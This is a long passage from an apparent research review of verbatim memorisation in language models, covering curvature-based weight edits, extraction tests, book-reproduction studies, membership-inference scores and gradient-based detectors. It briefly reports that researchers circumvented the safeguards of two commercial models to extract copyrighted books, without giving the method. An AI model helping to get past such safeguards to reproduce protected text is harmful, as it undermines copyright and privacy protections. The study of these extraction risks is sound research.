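| Pythia 6.9B, 374 redundant heads | 3,500 | 6.73 |
| Pythia 6.9B, 374 random heads | 4,751 | 17.20 |

Random removal also stopped most recitation, but it ruined GPT-2 XL's predictions and badly damaged Pythia's. A fall in recitation is therefore weak evidence by itself that an edit targets something specific to memorisation. The edit must also do little harm to predictions on ordinary text, as was the case for the redundant heads. Removing those heads may do more damage than the perplexity figures suggest, because perplexity was measured on the same kind of text that was used to choose them.

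Removing redundant heads affected memorised text more than other text. In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the average logit gap between the two most likely tokens on memorised passages corresponded to the first being about 6,600 times as probable as the second. After pruning, the ratio was about 37. On other passages, it fell only from about 7.5 to 6.4.

These heads are outside the MLP layers that Merullo and colleagues edited, so recitation must depend on several parts of the network working together. Damaging any of them could stop it, wherever the passage is stored. A more direct test of curvature would be to remove random eigenvector pairs from the same three MLP layers until perplexity reached 22.84, then compare how much recitation remained.

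### Which other abilities suffer

Low-curvature directions seem to hold more than memorised passages, because removing them also weakened some other abilities. Merullo and colleagues tested the edited 7-billion-parameter model on a range of benchmarks and expressed its performance as a share of the original model's. The share was 95% to 106% for logical reasoning, 93% to 99% for questions that came with a source text, 74% to 86% for factual questions without a source, 66% to 74% for mathematics, and 3% to 16% for recitation.

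The table gives a selection of the underlying scores. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems, while PopQA and TriviaQA test factual knowledge.

| Benchmark | Original model | Low-curvature edit | BalancedSubnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Computer science (MMLU-Pro) | 26.1% | 26.3% | 25.1% |
| TriviaQA with source text | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| TriviaQA without source text | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
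| PopQA | 80.7% | 59.8% | 77.9% |
| GSM8K | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Mathematics (MMLU-Pro) | 23.4% | 15.8% | 22.6% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% | 45.6% |

BalancedSubnet is a useful control because it raised perplexity slightly more than the low-curvature edit did. It still kept 97% of the original PopQA score and 90% of the GSM8K score, while the low-curvature edit kept 74% and 66%. General damage to the model therefore can't explain most of the losses in factual recall and arithmetic. It may explain more of the loss in counting objects, where the model did badly after both edits.

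The published benchmark tables don't include singular-value truncation, so it isn't clear whether these losses are specific to low-curvature directions or would follow from any compression of those layers. The improvement in Boolean expressions may be due to chance, since it amounts to 12 more correct answers out of 250. Some losses are larger than the grouped percentages suggest. On multi-step arithmetic, for example, the edited model kept only 40% of its original score.

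Merullo and colleagues then asked whether activations could explain which abilities the edit damaged. In the three edited layers, memorised text activated the low-curvature end of the spectrum about 1.6 times as strongly as questions from OpenBookQA, a science benchmark on which the edited model still did well. Simple sums activated that end more strongly than clean text did, and the edit badly damaged the model's ability to do them. These results support their account, but the published comparison covers only four tasks. As before, the activations also reflect how unusual each task's text is.

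### Memorised answers or narrow mechanisms?

The model may have memorised the answers, which would explain the losses. It might have seen "30 + 60 = 90" often enough to store the result as it would store a phrase. Alternatively, the model may calculate the answers using directions that few other tasks need. Changing the weights along those directions would then have little effect on the average loss, even though the directions support a general skill. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open and cite work on each side, including evidence that models do arithmetic with a collection of narrow rules of thumb and evidence that they add numbers using trigonometric structure.

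In one GSM8K problem, the model had to find how many sheep three cities have together. The edited model gave the same reasoning as the original and correctly worked out that the cities had 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but added these to get 220 instead of 260. Mathematics scores also fell after the edit, while computer science scores held steady. Both results suggest that the edit damages calculation more than the ability to set up a problem, but neither shows whether it removed stored answers or a procedure for calculating them.

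The simple sums that Merullo and colleagues used can't settle this either. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, and a corpus of trillions of tokens could easily contain the sum of every pair. Sums of two six-digit numbers would be a better test, because there are about 810 billion of them. If the original model could solve sums absent from its training data and the edited model could not, the edit must have damaged a procedure.

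For facts, the edit's effect is more clearly related to frequency. On a benchmark of factual relations, the edited model did about as well as the original on common ones, such as a country's largest city. On the rarest, such as a company's chief executive, its accuracy fell by 78%. Merullo and colleagues ordered the relations by a related measure from an earlier OLMo model, trained on a different dataset, rather than by counting the facts in OLMo 2's training data.

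This result fits the averaging argument, but it is equally consistent with both readings. The model might store a rarely mentioned chief executive's name like a memorised phrase, or retrieve it through a general mechanism that relies on a direction specific to that company. In both cases, few passages would need the direction. Low curvature indicates that a direction is rarely used, and memorised passages are only one kind of rarely used content.

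A page of sums or a list of obscure company executives might activate low-curvature directions as strongly as the forum post about the bicycle seatpost does. Strong activation would therefore not prove that the model had memorised the post.

### Why studies point to different layers

Merullo and colleagues edited layers about three-quarters of the way through the model, whereas several studies have linked memorisation to the lower layers. The table compares their results.

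| Study | Model | What it measured | Where the effect was strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merullo and colleagues | OLMo 2 7B | Best result from removing low-curvature MLP directions | Layers 23 to 25 of 32 |
| Merullo and colleagues | Vision transformer | The same, for wrong image labels | First and last layers |
| Bernstein and colleagues | Three-block Transformer trained on number tasks | The same, for memorised rules | MLP of the second block |
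| Stoehr and colleagues | GPT-Neo 125M | Share of a passage's gradient in each layer | Lower layers |
| Eichin and colleagues | Pythia 1B | Alignment of passages with their own training updates | Lower layers, especially MLPs |
| *Guess or Recall?* | Pythia 12B | Attention patterns that identify types of memorised text | Layer 6 for predictable text, final layers for the rest |

Part of the disagreement may come from the kind of text studied. *Guess or Recall?* trained image-recognition networks to classify passages from a language model's attention patterns. It divided extractable passages into those whose continuation the model could largely guess from the prefix and those it had to recall. The lower layers were important for guessed passages, and the final layers for recalled ones. It also found that 54% of the samples in Stoehr and colleagues' dataset were code, which is often predictable.

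This can't be the whole explanation, because the passages that Eichin and colleagues studied included no code or repetitive text. Their results also depended on what they measured. During training, memorised passages aligned most with updates to the MLP layers, but most of the weights whose removal stopped the model reciting them were in the attention layers. The layers where a passage has its largest gradients therefore need not be the ones where damage most easily stops recitation.

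Different layers may also play different roles in recitation. Chen and colleagues converted the internal activations at each layer into token probabilities. Probabilities rose sharply in the later layers for both memorised and unmemorised text, but memorised tokens became highly predictable well before the final layer. They also found that noise disrupted the early layers most. Based on both findings, they suggested that early layers prepare the information for exact recall and later layers turn it into output. If so, an edit at layers 23 to 25 could interrupt recitation that began in much earlier layers.

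Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, also divide recitation into stages. They searched for circuits, small sets of connected components that perform a function. Circuits that could start a recitation could also continue it, but some circuits could only continue it. Mechanisms that prevented recitation worked across different kinds of text, while those that triggered it depended more on context. This could explain how one edit suppresses recitation of both web pages and quotations, even if the model doesn't store them in a single place.

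The search selected layers 23 to 25 because editing them gave the best balance between reducing recitation and preserving general performance. They are not necessarily where most memorised text is stored. An early layer could contain just as much and still be a poor choice, because removing directions there would disrupt all the later layers.

### Attempts to repeat the result

In the closest follow-up, Bernstein and colleagues used the exact Fisher matrix, so the K-FAC approximation can't explain the effect in their small networks. They also distinguish this kind of edit from unlearning, because the edit removes memorised content in bulk and cannot target chosen examples.

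Clean data improved the separation in those networks, but Merullo and colleagues did not test whether it would do the same in OLMo 2. They estimated curvature on the training corpus, which contains the memorised passages. Repeating the analysis after filtering out extractable text would show whether those passages noticeably affect the estimates.

The unofficial reproduction project lists the published figures as targets but has not yet reported its own results. Its developer, omrifahn, notes that the paper does not specify which layers to edit in the 1-billion-parameter model, and proposes layers 11 to 13 of 16 because their depth is similar to that of the layers edited in the larger model. The project's instructions also use a model from the first OLMo generation instead of OLMo 2, so the results would not be directly comparable with the published ones.

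Goodfire calls its method immature, and says that the edits can be "heavy-handed" and may miss some memorised examples. As one remedy, it suggests retraining the edited model on useful abilities it has lost, such as arithmetic. The model would then need to be tested again for recitation, given the warning that memorised text can return after further training.

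## How closely do the flags match verbatim reproduction?

The flags match verbatim reproduction only loosely. Models reproduce some passages that have low scores and fail to reproduce others that have high ones. Reproduction tests also give different results depending on the prompt, the length of the continuation and the number of small differences allowed, so when a flag and a test conflict, either may be wrong.

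The table sorts cases from three studies by whether a score would flag the passage and whether the model reproduces it.

| | Model reproduces it | Model does not reproduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Eichin and colleagues: recited passages in Pythia 1B, with self-alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 | Meeus and colleagues: unique answers in GPT-Neo 1.3B, with self-influence of 1.410 but BLEU overlap of only 0.070 |
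| Not flagged | Meeus and colleagues: answers with near-duplicates, with self-influence of 0.495 and BLEU overlap of 0.363. Liu and colleagues: patterns such as Roman numerals (no score measured, but a low one expected) | Eichin and colleagues: control passages in Pythia 1B, with self-alignment of about 0.18 |

"Flagged" means scoring above a threshold set between the two group averages in the same study. Individual passages can fall on the opposite side of the threshold from their group's average, so the cells show that each outcome occurs but not how often. The answers with near-duplicates are only a partial case of reproduction, since their overlap with the originals was far from complete. Curvature has no entry because Merullo and colleagues compared groups of text and did not score individual passages.

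### Why the cases fall where they do

Duplicated text appears in both rows of the "reproduces" column because the two studies used different scores. Near-duplicates lower a passage's self-influence, but they don't lower its self-alignment, which compares the passage's gradient with the update from a single occurrence. A detector based on self-alignment might therefore flag the Gettysburg Address even if one based on self-influence missed it. Neither study tested both scores on the same passages.

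The unique answers show how a passage can have a high score without being extractable. Training on one of these answers reduced the model's loss on it by an average of 1.410. If the loss is averaged over tokens, as is usual, the typical probability of a correct token roughly quadrupled. That could mean a rise from 5% to 20%, and a token with a probability of 20% often won't be the model's top choice.

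Of the two cases in the "not flagged, reproduced" cell, only the answers with near-duplicates are detector errors, because the model learnt them from the training data. The detector is right not to flag the Roman numerals, which the model can continue without having memorised them.

### Completing text that was not in the training data

Liu and colleagues deleted passages from the training data and retrained models of four sizes, from 350 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Before the deletion, the models could complete between 76,648 and 175,813 passages, each with a 25-token prompt and a 25-token continuation. The retrained models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages, and that share was fairly stable across model sizes. Liu and colleagues found no remaining completion that went beyond piecing together similar text or continuing a recognisable pattern.

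*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) set up the same test on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, removing 1,000 memorised passages. Many of the passages this model could complete were licences and other boilerplate. Such text tends to exist in many slightly different versions, so deleting the exact copies may leave most of the text the model can learn a passage from.

Liu and colleagues also showed that a model can learn a text from altered copies alone. They took texts too recent to be in the models' training data, such as a social-media post about tokenisation, and fine-tuned the models on up to 2,000 corrupted versions of each. Even a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learnt to complete the post word for word when about half the tokens in every version had been replaced at random. Training on short, overlapping chunks of a text worked much less well. In the successful cases, no single training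 passage was the source, so a detector that scored each version separately could find only a small influence from each.

*The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) measured how much altered copies contribute to memorisation. It inserted artificial passages into a model's training data and tested how well membership inference could detect them. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, detection scored 0.90 with ten exact copies and 0.87 with ten copies that had four tokens changed. With about a third of the tokens changed, ten copies gave a score of 0.68, compared with 0.59 for a single exact copy. This is evidence that the model retained something from the altered copies, but it doesn't show that the model could recite the original.

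Cooper and colleagues dispute the conclusion that verbatim completion is unreliable evidence of memorisation. They argue that a near-duplicate should count as training data because the model has seen its content, even if the wording differs slightly. The disagreement is largely about what "in the training data" means. Both sides accept that a model can learn a passage from similar text, so it often makes sense for a detector to score near-duplicates as a group.

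A book can also seem memorised because of what it quotes. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested Phi 4 in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. The model's developers did not train it on whole copyrighted books, but it could complete text in four small areas of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates. These were widely copied quotations that the model had probably learnt elsewhere, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

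### How the result depends on the test

Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10 to 20% of the listed passages, even though only a small fraction of tokens came out differently. The strict test is fragile because one changed token is enough to fail a passage. A 0.5% chance of a change at each of 32 positions would make about 15% of passages fail. They therefore question whether strict 32-token matching is a robust definition of memorisation.

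Exact matching and greedy decoding also miss a lot of text that a model nearly reproduces or often reproduces. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* compared four tests on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, each with a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation.

| Share of passages counted as extractable | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
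|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Random sampling, with a probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The most permissive test finds more than four times as many passages as the strictest. The rates for Wikipedia text written after the model's training stayed close to zero, so false positives don't explain the difference. The sampling figures may be too low, because the search can miss matching outputs.

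An exact-match test can miss a passage that a model is likely to reproduce with small changes. Given the text before one passage in *The Great Gatsby*, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 1 model had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact continuation. A slightly different version had a 14.8% chance, so greedy decoding chose it and the exact test recorded a failure. Yet the model had at least a 71.6% chance of producing a version within five edits of the original. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 1,606 passages from the novel counted as extractable only when small edits were allowed, some as minor as a space after a dash. Allowing small differences also raised the share of famous quotations counted as reproduced after Merullo and colleagues' low-curvature edit.

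Correcting for false positives can reverse a comparison between short and long continuations. Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B reproduced ten-token continuations about ten times as often as 50-token ones. They then scored each continuation by its probability and set the threshold so that only about 0.1% of unseen passages would pass. After subtracting this false-positive rate, they found evidence of memorisation for 2.64% of passages with 50-token continuations but only 1.06% with ten-token ones. Short continuations are easier to produce, but unseen text is also easier to predict at that length, so the threshold has to be much higher.

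When Cooper, Lemley and colleagues increased the prompt from 25 to 800 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B could complete more of several books in its training data. The gains shrank as the prompt grew, and the model still could not complete parts of some books.

Tests can also be too lenient. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* reported that fine-tuned versions of large models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objected that this figure includes matches as short as five words, pooled over 100 attempts per excerpt. The usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts also included detailed summaries of the excerpts, from which a capable model could rebuild short phrases.

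The reported results support the objection. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no output matched its own excerpt for more than 20 words. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on synthetic stories, used as a control, covered 19.4% of *The Handmaid's Tale*, with a longest match of 18 words. The paper includes no such test on books published after the models were trained, so readers can't tell from its coverage figures whether the overlap is memorisation or coincidence. Cooper, who helped design rival measures, accepts that the paper's matches of several hundred words are genuine.

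### What a model can reproduce and what it tends to reproduce

Most extraction tests give the model the opening of a training passage, which few users would do. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared these tests, which they call tests of capability, with tests of propensity, which examine what models write when nobody is trying to extract anything.

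The researchers used three models with fully public training data: Comma, which has 7 billion parameters; DFM Decoder, which is Comma trained further on mostly Danish text; and OLMo 3 32B. They checked DFM Decoder against both its original and its Danish training data, which made four pairings of model and corpus. For each pairing, they generated 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens in each of five settings, or 200,000 outputs across all pairings, and searched the whole corpus for matches. They removed any natural-sentence prompt that occurred in the training data. The table omits the fifth setting, in which the prompt was a single common word.

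| Prompt | Outputs with a match of at least 50 tokens |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentences from unseen sources similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| First 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| None | 1.9–41.4% |

Natural sentences rarely led to long copying, but an empty prompt often did. OLMo 3's rate of long copying was 41.4% with no prompt and about 9% with openings from training documents. Most of the unprompted copying was boilerplate or code. Of 100 matching OLMo 3 outputs that Barmina and colleagues examined, 72 were coding exercises or other code. Duplication does not explain all of the copying. When they counted only text that occurs once in the corpus, 6.6% of Comma's unprompted outputs still contained a long match, compared with 5.1% of those prompted with training text.

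Repeated attempts raise the rates. With ten outputs per prompt, at least one contained a long match for 3.3% to 7.2% of the everyday sentences and 21.1% to 35.9% of the training openings. The study covered only base models, which have had no training as chatbots, and its prompts were not a sample of real user requests, so the rates for a chatbot in ordinary use could be higher or lower.

When the prompt was the opening of a training document, only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs reproduced that document's next 50 tokens. Most of the long matches came from other documents. An extraction test therefore shows only whether the model reproduces a passage when prompted with the opening of that passage's document. A flag that looks like a false alarm could be for a passage that the model reproduces in response to a different prompt. Checking this would require searching a large set of outputs for the flagged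 passages, which Barmina and colleagues' method makes possible for models with open training data.

### How much of a book can models reproduce?

Models can reproduce very little of most books, but there are striking exceptions. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers used for training. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection. For two individual books, the table shows the share of the text that lies within at least one 50-token continuation that the model would produce with the stated probability, given the 50 tokens before it.

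| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, at least 1% | The same, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 43.26% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 4.40% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% |

These figures describe separate pieces of text, each with its own prompt. The researchers also showed that Llama 3.1 70B could generate almost the whole *Harry Potter* book in one run from the book's first few words. For most of the 200 books, less than 2% of the text was extractable, even with a probability threshold of 0.1%.

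Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the right order. By this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8%, Grok 3 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4.0%. The longest passage ranged from 821 words for GPT-4.1 to 9,070 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude reproduced at least 94% of each of four books, two of them still in copyright.

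Most of the experiments on in-copyright books yielded 10% or less. Ahmed and colleagues had to circumvent the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of the other two models, so the figures measure what the models can reproduce more than what they tend to reproduce. They also used different settings for each model and mostly report the best run, so the percentages can't be used to rank the models, and they don't cover models released since.

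Self-influence may fail to flag memorised text from popular books. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues expected these books to be memorised more often because other sources repeat their text. If that is the reason, the books that a model can reproduce at greatest length would also be the ones whose individual copies have low self-influence. Neither book study computed gradient scores, so this remains a prediction.

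### What a flag implies, and what reproduction implies

A flag raises the chance that a model can reproduce a passage, but that chance is usually very low to begin with. Suppose a detector flags 75% of extractable passages and 25% of the rest. These rates would match the 75.0% accuracy that Eichin and colleagues' gradient features reached early in training, if false alarms and misses were equally common. With the exact greedy test on Wikipedia, 0.61% of passages are extractable, and a flagged passage would have a 1.8% chance of being extractable. With the most permissive test, 2.57% are extractable, and the chance for a flagged passage would be 7.3%. The flag roughly triples the chance in both cases, but more than 90% of flagged passages would not be extractable.

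Adding the loss raised the accuracy to 90.6%, which would raise the chances to 5.6% and 20% on the same assumption. These chances are illustrative, because the error rates come from a different model and from passages the researchers had selected.

Verbatim reproduction is a poor guide to a passage's self-influence score unless we know how the model came to produce the text. A low score is expected for a much-copied speech and correct for a counting sequence, which is easy to guess. Reproduced text should score high mainly when it has no near-duplicates and is hard to guess, like the forum post about the bicycle seatpost. Even for such rare passages, self-alignment in Pythia 1B was only modestly higher than for the controls.

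## How could these methods be used to flag passages in practice?

Anyone with a model's weights and a training passage can check whether the passage is extractable by running the model on it once. Most gradient methods take more computation and none is as accurate, so they are worth using only for what the direct test can't show, such as which passages a half-trained model will go on to memorise. Curvature studies of language models report group averages and the effects of edits, and nobody appears to have tested curvature as a detector for individual passages.

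### The direct test

The extraction test flags memorised passages directly, and it has a faster version that doesn't generate any text. Merullo and colleagues used this version to collect their memorised passages, running each whole passage through the model in a single pass and checking whether every one of the 48 continuation tokens was the model's top choice. Apart from small numerical differences, this gives the same result as greedy decoding. If the first token is the top choice, greedy decoding would also produce it, so the context for the second token would be the same, and this reasoning applies to each later token.

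The same pass also gives the probability of generating the continuation by random sampling, which Cooper and colleagues used in their study of books.

A forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per weight per token. Testing a million 64-token passages on a 7-billion-parameter model therefore takes about $9\times10^{17}$ operations, or 75 minutes on a GPU that sustains 200 trillion operations a second. Computing a gradient for each passage would take about three times as long.

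### Loss and membership-inference scores

The forward pass also gives the passage's loss, which is the simplest score to compare with a threshold. Membership-inference methods refine this score. For example, Min-K%, from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), averages the log-probabilities of only the 20% of tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. It is based on the hypothesis that unseen text is more likely to contain a few words with very low probability.

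Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, first compare each token with the alternatives the model considered:

$$s_t=\frac{\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the model's predicted distribution for that position. The passage's score is the average of the lowest 20% of the $s_t$ values. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.2, which gives the same loss however the remaining probability is distributed. If eight other tokens have 0.1 each, the correct token is the most likely and $s_t$ is 2. If one other token has 0.8, $s_t$ is −2.

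The method is motivated by curvature in the input, so it does not depend on whether memorised text lies in low-curvature directions of the weights. For continuous data, maximum-likelihood training tends to place training examples at or near local peaks of the model's probability, where the second derivatives with respect to the input are negative. Tokens are not continuous, so the method instead checks whether the actual token has a high probability relative to the alternatives.

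A negative $s_t$ on any token of a continuation rules out greedy extraction, because the model's top choice always has at least the average log-probability. Positive scores do not show that a continuation can be extracted, since a token can be more likely than average without being the model's top choice. The counting sequence would also have no negative scores, whether or not the model had trained on it.

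The published tests measure how well these scores separate training text from unseen text. The table gives the probability that a random training passage outranks a random unseen one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Benchmark | Loss | Min-K% | Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA, 32-token passages, average of five models | 0.665 | 0.678 | 0.783 |
| MIMIR, Pythia 12B, average of seven text sources | 0.549 | 0.559 | 0.587 |

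WikiMIA separates training text from unseen text by date, so a detector can benefit from differences in subject matter. MIMIR is a fairer test because it draws both from the same dataset, and even the best of these scores is not much better than guessing on it. *Perturb Your Data* (2025), a paper on watermarking training data, found a similar weakness when it trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model further. Min-K%++ was the best method when the target passages were mixed with 500 million other tokens, but it was no better than chance when they were mixed with 5 billion.

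More computation helps only somewhat. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) trained many reference models to calibrate their attack on models with up to a billion parameters. The attack worked, but its ranking score stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. In *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models*, Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues (2025) warn that existing methods often mistake unseen text for training text.

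People without access to token probabilities have fewer options. *WildTrace* (2026) compares methods of detecting training data, including two that work from sampled responses. Both look for outputs that are unusually similar to one another.

### What the gradient methods need

| Method | Access | Computation per passage | Published accuracy for verbatim reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | Weights, sample of typical text | One gradient, multiplied by the inverse curvature | None found |
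| Influence tracing | Weights, training data | One gradient per candidate source | For finding sources only |
| Training-gradient features | A checkpoint, typical training text, labelled passages | About 100 gradients | Up to 96.1%, on 128 passages |
| Low-curvature activation | Weights, typical text, labelled passages for choosing layers | One forward pass | None found |

### Flagging by self-influence

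1. Run the model on a sample of typical text and fit the EK-FAC curvature matrices. This happens once per model.
2. Compute the gradient of the passage's loss, summed over its tokens.
3. Express the gradient in the eigenvector basis, square each component, divide it by its eigenvalue plus the damping constant, and add up the results.
4. Score several thousand clean passages of the same length and genre, with similar loss. Set the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, such as 0.1%, exceed it.
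5. Flag the passage if its score exceeds the threshold.

Matching on loss in step 4 matters because text that the model has failed to learn can also have very high self-influence. Matching doesn't help detect passages that the model fits almost perfectly, because their gradients may be too small to produce a noticeable self-influence score.

The first step, fitting a curvature matrix, is slow enough that *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) describes it as worthwhile only for people who need many scores. The paper's alternative avoids this step by sampling many settings of the weights near the trained ones. On the largest Pythia models tested, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC at measuring the influence of 400 training sequences on 18 queries.

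Quinzan and colleagues give the closest working example of a threshold based on clean data. They estimate how much training on each response to a prompt would change the model's weights, then test whether a batch of prompts differs from a harmless reference set. Their ranking score reached 0.98 when a moderate or large share of the batch was malicious. Pooling many prompts averages out the noise in individual scores, so a detector for single passages would probably do worse. Their method also targeted insecure code, which need not be memorised.

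### Flagging by influence tracing

1. Fit the curvature matrices as above.
2. Split a model output into a prompt and a completion. Compute the gradient of the completion's log-probability and multiply it by the damped inverse curvature matrix.
3. Choose candidate training sequences, either by word overlap or by taking a large sample of the corpus.
4. Compute each candidate's gradient and take its dot product with the vector from step 2.
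5. Read the highest-ranked sequences and flag those that contain the wording of the output.

Step 5 relies on comparing text because the source of a recited line, such as the opening of *Anna Karenina*, can have a lower influence score than a source the answer does not copy. Grosse and colleagues estimate that searching a whole pretraining corpus would cost millions of dollars, though processing many queries together spreads that cost across them.

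The computation is much more manageable for small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* used 190 GPU-hours to fit the curvature and score the training sentences. Training the study's 275 models took about 5,700 hours on a faster type of GPU, but nearly all of those models were trained to check the results.

Saving the gradients for later queries requires compression. In 16-bit precision, the full gradient of a 7-billion-parameter model is 14 gigabytes, so a million would need 14 petabytes. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), a study that traces safety failures to training data, uses the compressed format from *LoRIF*, which stores 64 numbers per layer instead of the 1,024 in an earlier format. For a model with 100 such layers, a million passages would take about 26 gigabytes at four bytes per number. *LoRIF* built a reusable index of this kind for a 70-billion-parameter model and 3.8 million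 fine-tuning examples. Pretraining corpora are far larger, and exact-match search is the easier way to find a verbatim source in them.

### Flagging by training-gradient features

1. Save a checkpoint partway through training, with the optimiser's internal state if possible.
2. Insert the passage into a batch of ordinary training text and simulate one update.
3. Record the passage's loss, its sensitivity, the size of its own update, and its alignment with that update, with other training text and with weight decay.
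4. Train a linear classifier on passages whose eventual outcome is known, probably from an earlier model.
5. Flag the passage if the classifier's output exceeds a threshold.

Eichin and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5, which suits their sample because half of it was memorised. A real training set would need a higher threshold, since most of its passages are not memorised.

A missing optimiser state may not be a serious obstacle. Eichin and colleagues estimated AdamW's rescaling and calculated that doing so would cause an error of about 4% in the update if gradient noise followed a normal distribution. The computation is harder to avoid. By the same arithmetic as for the direct test, computing 100 gradients for each of a million passages would take about 16 days on one GPU, compared with 75 minutes for that test.

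### Flagging by low-curvature activation

A detector based on curvature might work as follows:

1. Collect activations and output gradients from about 20 million tokens, and find the curvature eigenvectors of each layer.
2. Use known memorised passages to choose which layers to measure.
3. Run the passage through the model. Measure its average activation along the half of the eigenvectors with the lowest curvature and along the tenth with the highest.
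4. Divide the first figure by the second.
5. Flag the passage if the ratio exceeds nearly all those of clean passages in the same genre.

This would require little computation once the eigenvectors were available. However, the average activation ratios that Merullo and colleagues published don't determine how accurate a detector would be. Suppose memorised passages activate the low-curvature directions 23.1% more strongly on average, as in one layer of their model. If individual passages varied around their group's average with a standard deviation of 10%, a random memorised passage would outrank a random clean one about 95% of the time. With a standard deviation of 50%, the figure would be only 63%. (Both figures assume a normal distribution.)

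Merullo and colleagues also warn that their estimates of the smallest eigenvalues could be numerically unstable. This did not affect their edit, but it could affect a detector that relied on those eigenvalues.

Newer studies of the curvature of individual examples do not fill the gap. Bernstein and colleagues examined individual examples only in image classifiers. Sule and colleagues trained diffusion models and found that copied images had higher curvature than others when memorisation began, but they could not use curvature to tell how often the model copied a particular image.

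### Why most flags could be wrong

Suppose 1% of a million training passages are memorised, and a detector is right 96% of the time on both memorised and unmemorised passages.

| | Memorised | Not memorised | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,600 | 39,600 | 49,200 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 950,400 | 950,800 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 9,600 of the 49,200 flags are correct, or about one in five. The detector misclassifies 4% of both memorised and unmemorised passages, but there are 99 times as many unmemorised ones. To make nine out of ten flags correct while still finding the same share of memorised passages, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.11% instead of 4%.

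Confirming such a low rate takes a large clean sample. Eichin and colleagues had 64 control passages. Even a detector that flagged none of them could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 4.6%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean passages with no false alarms.

Running the direct test on the flagged passages would remove the false alarms, at least for the prefix and continuation tested. On the 7-billion-parameter model, testing the 49,200 flagged passages would take less than four minutes. But testing all one million passages would take only 75 minutes and would also find the 400 that the detector missed. A gradient score is therefore a poor first filter for extraction from a finished model.

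### Where the extra computation could pay off

A developer checking whether benchmark questions leaked into the training data should start with a text search. Outsiders without access to the data can try membership scores. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* applied one such score, Min-K%, to contaminated test examples and copyrighted books. These scores can also pick up some reworded text that an exact-match test would miss. In the Min-K%++ experiments, paraphrasing the WikiMIA passages lowered the ranking score from 0.783 to 0.759 for 32-token passages and from 0.772 to 0.706 for 128-token ones.

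Influence tracing could help with the harder question of whether reworded copies contributed to a correct answer. *LoRIF* lists diagnosing contamination among the uses of such methods. However, a textbook chapter that teaches the relevant skill could also score highly, so someone would still have to read the top results and judge whether they amounted to a leak.

For a privacy review, the direct test should again come first, using several prefixes and both greedy decoding and random sampling. Self-influence might then help reviewers choose which of the remaining passages to test thousands more times. It is better suited to passages like the forum post about the bicycle seatpost than to the Gettysburg Address, because near-duplicates lower the score. Reviewers also have to consider whether a record's mere presence in the training data is sensitive. If it is, they also need membership inference,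 which tests whether someone could detect that presence.

Gradient features have the clearest advantage when a developer is choosing text to remove before the model has memorised it, because the direct test only detects text that the model already reproduces. Before fine-tuning, the one-step measurements that Borkar and colleagues used require little enough computation to apply widely. During pretraining, a developer could reserve the slower features for a shortlist, such as 10,000 passages that contain personal details. Computing the features for that many passages would take under four hours on one GPU with the 7-billion-parameter model. The developer would also need to remove near-duplicates of any flagged passage, since the model could still learn the text from them.

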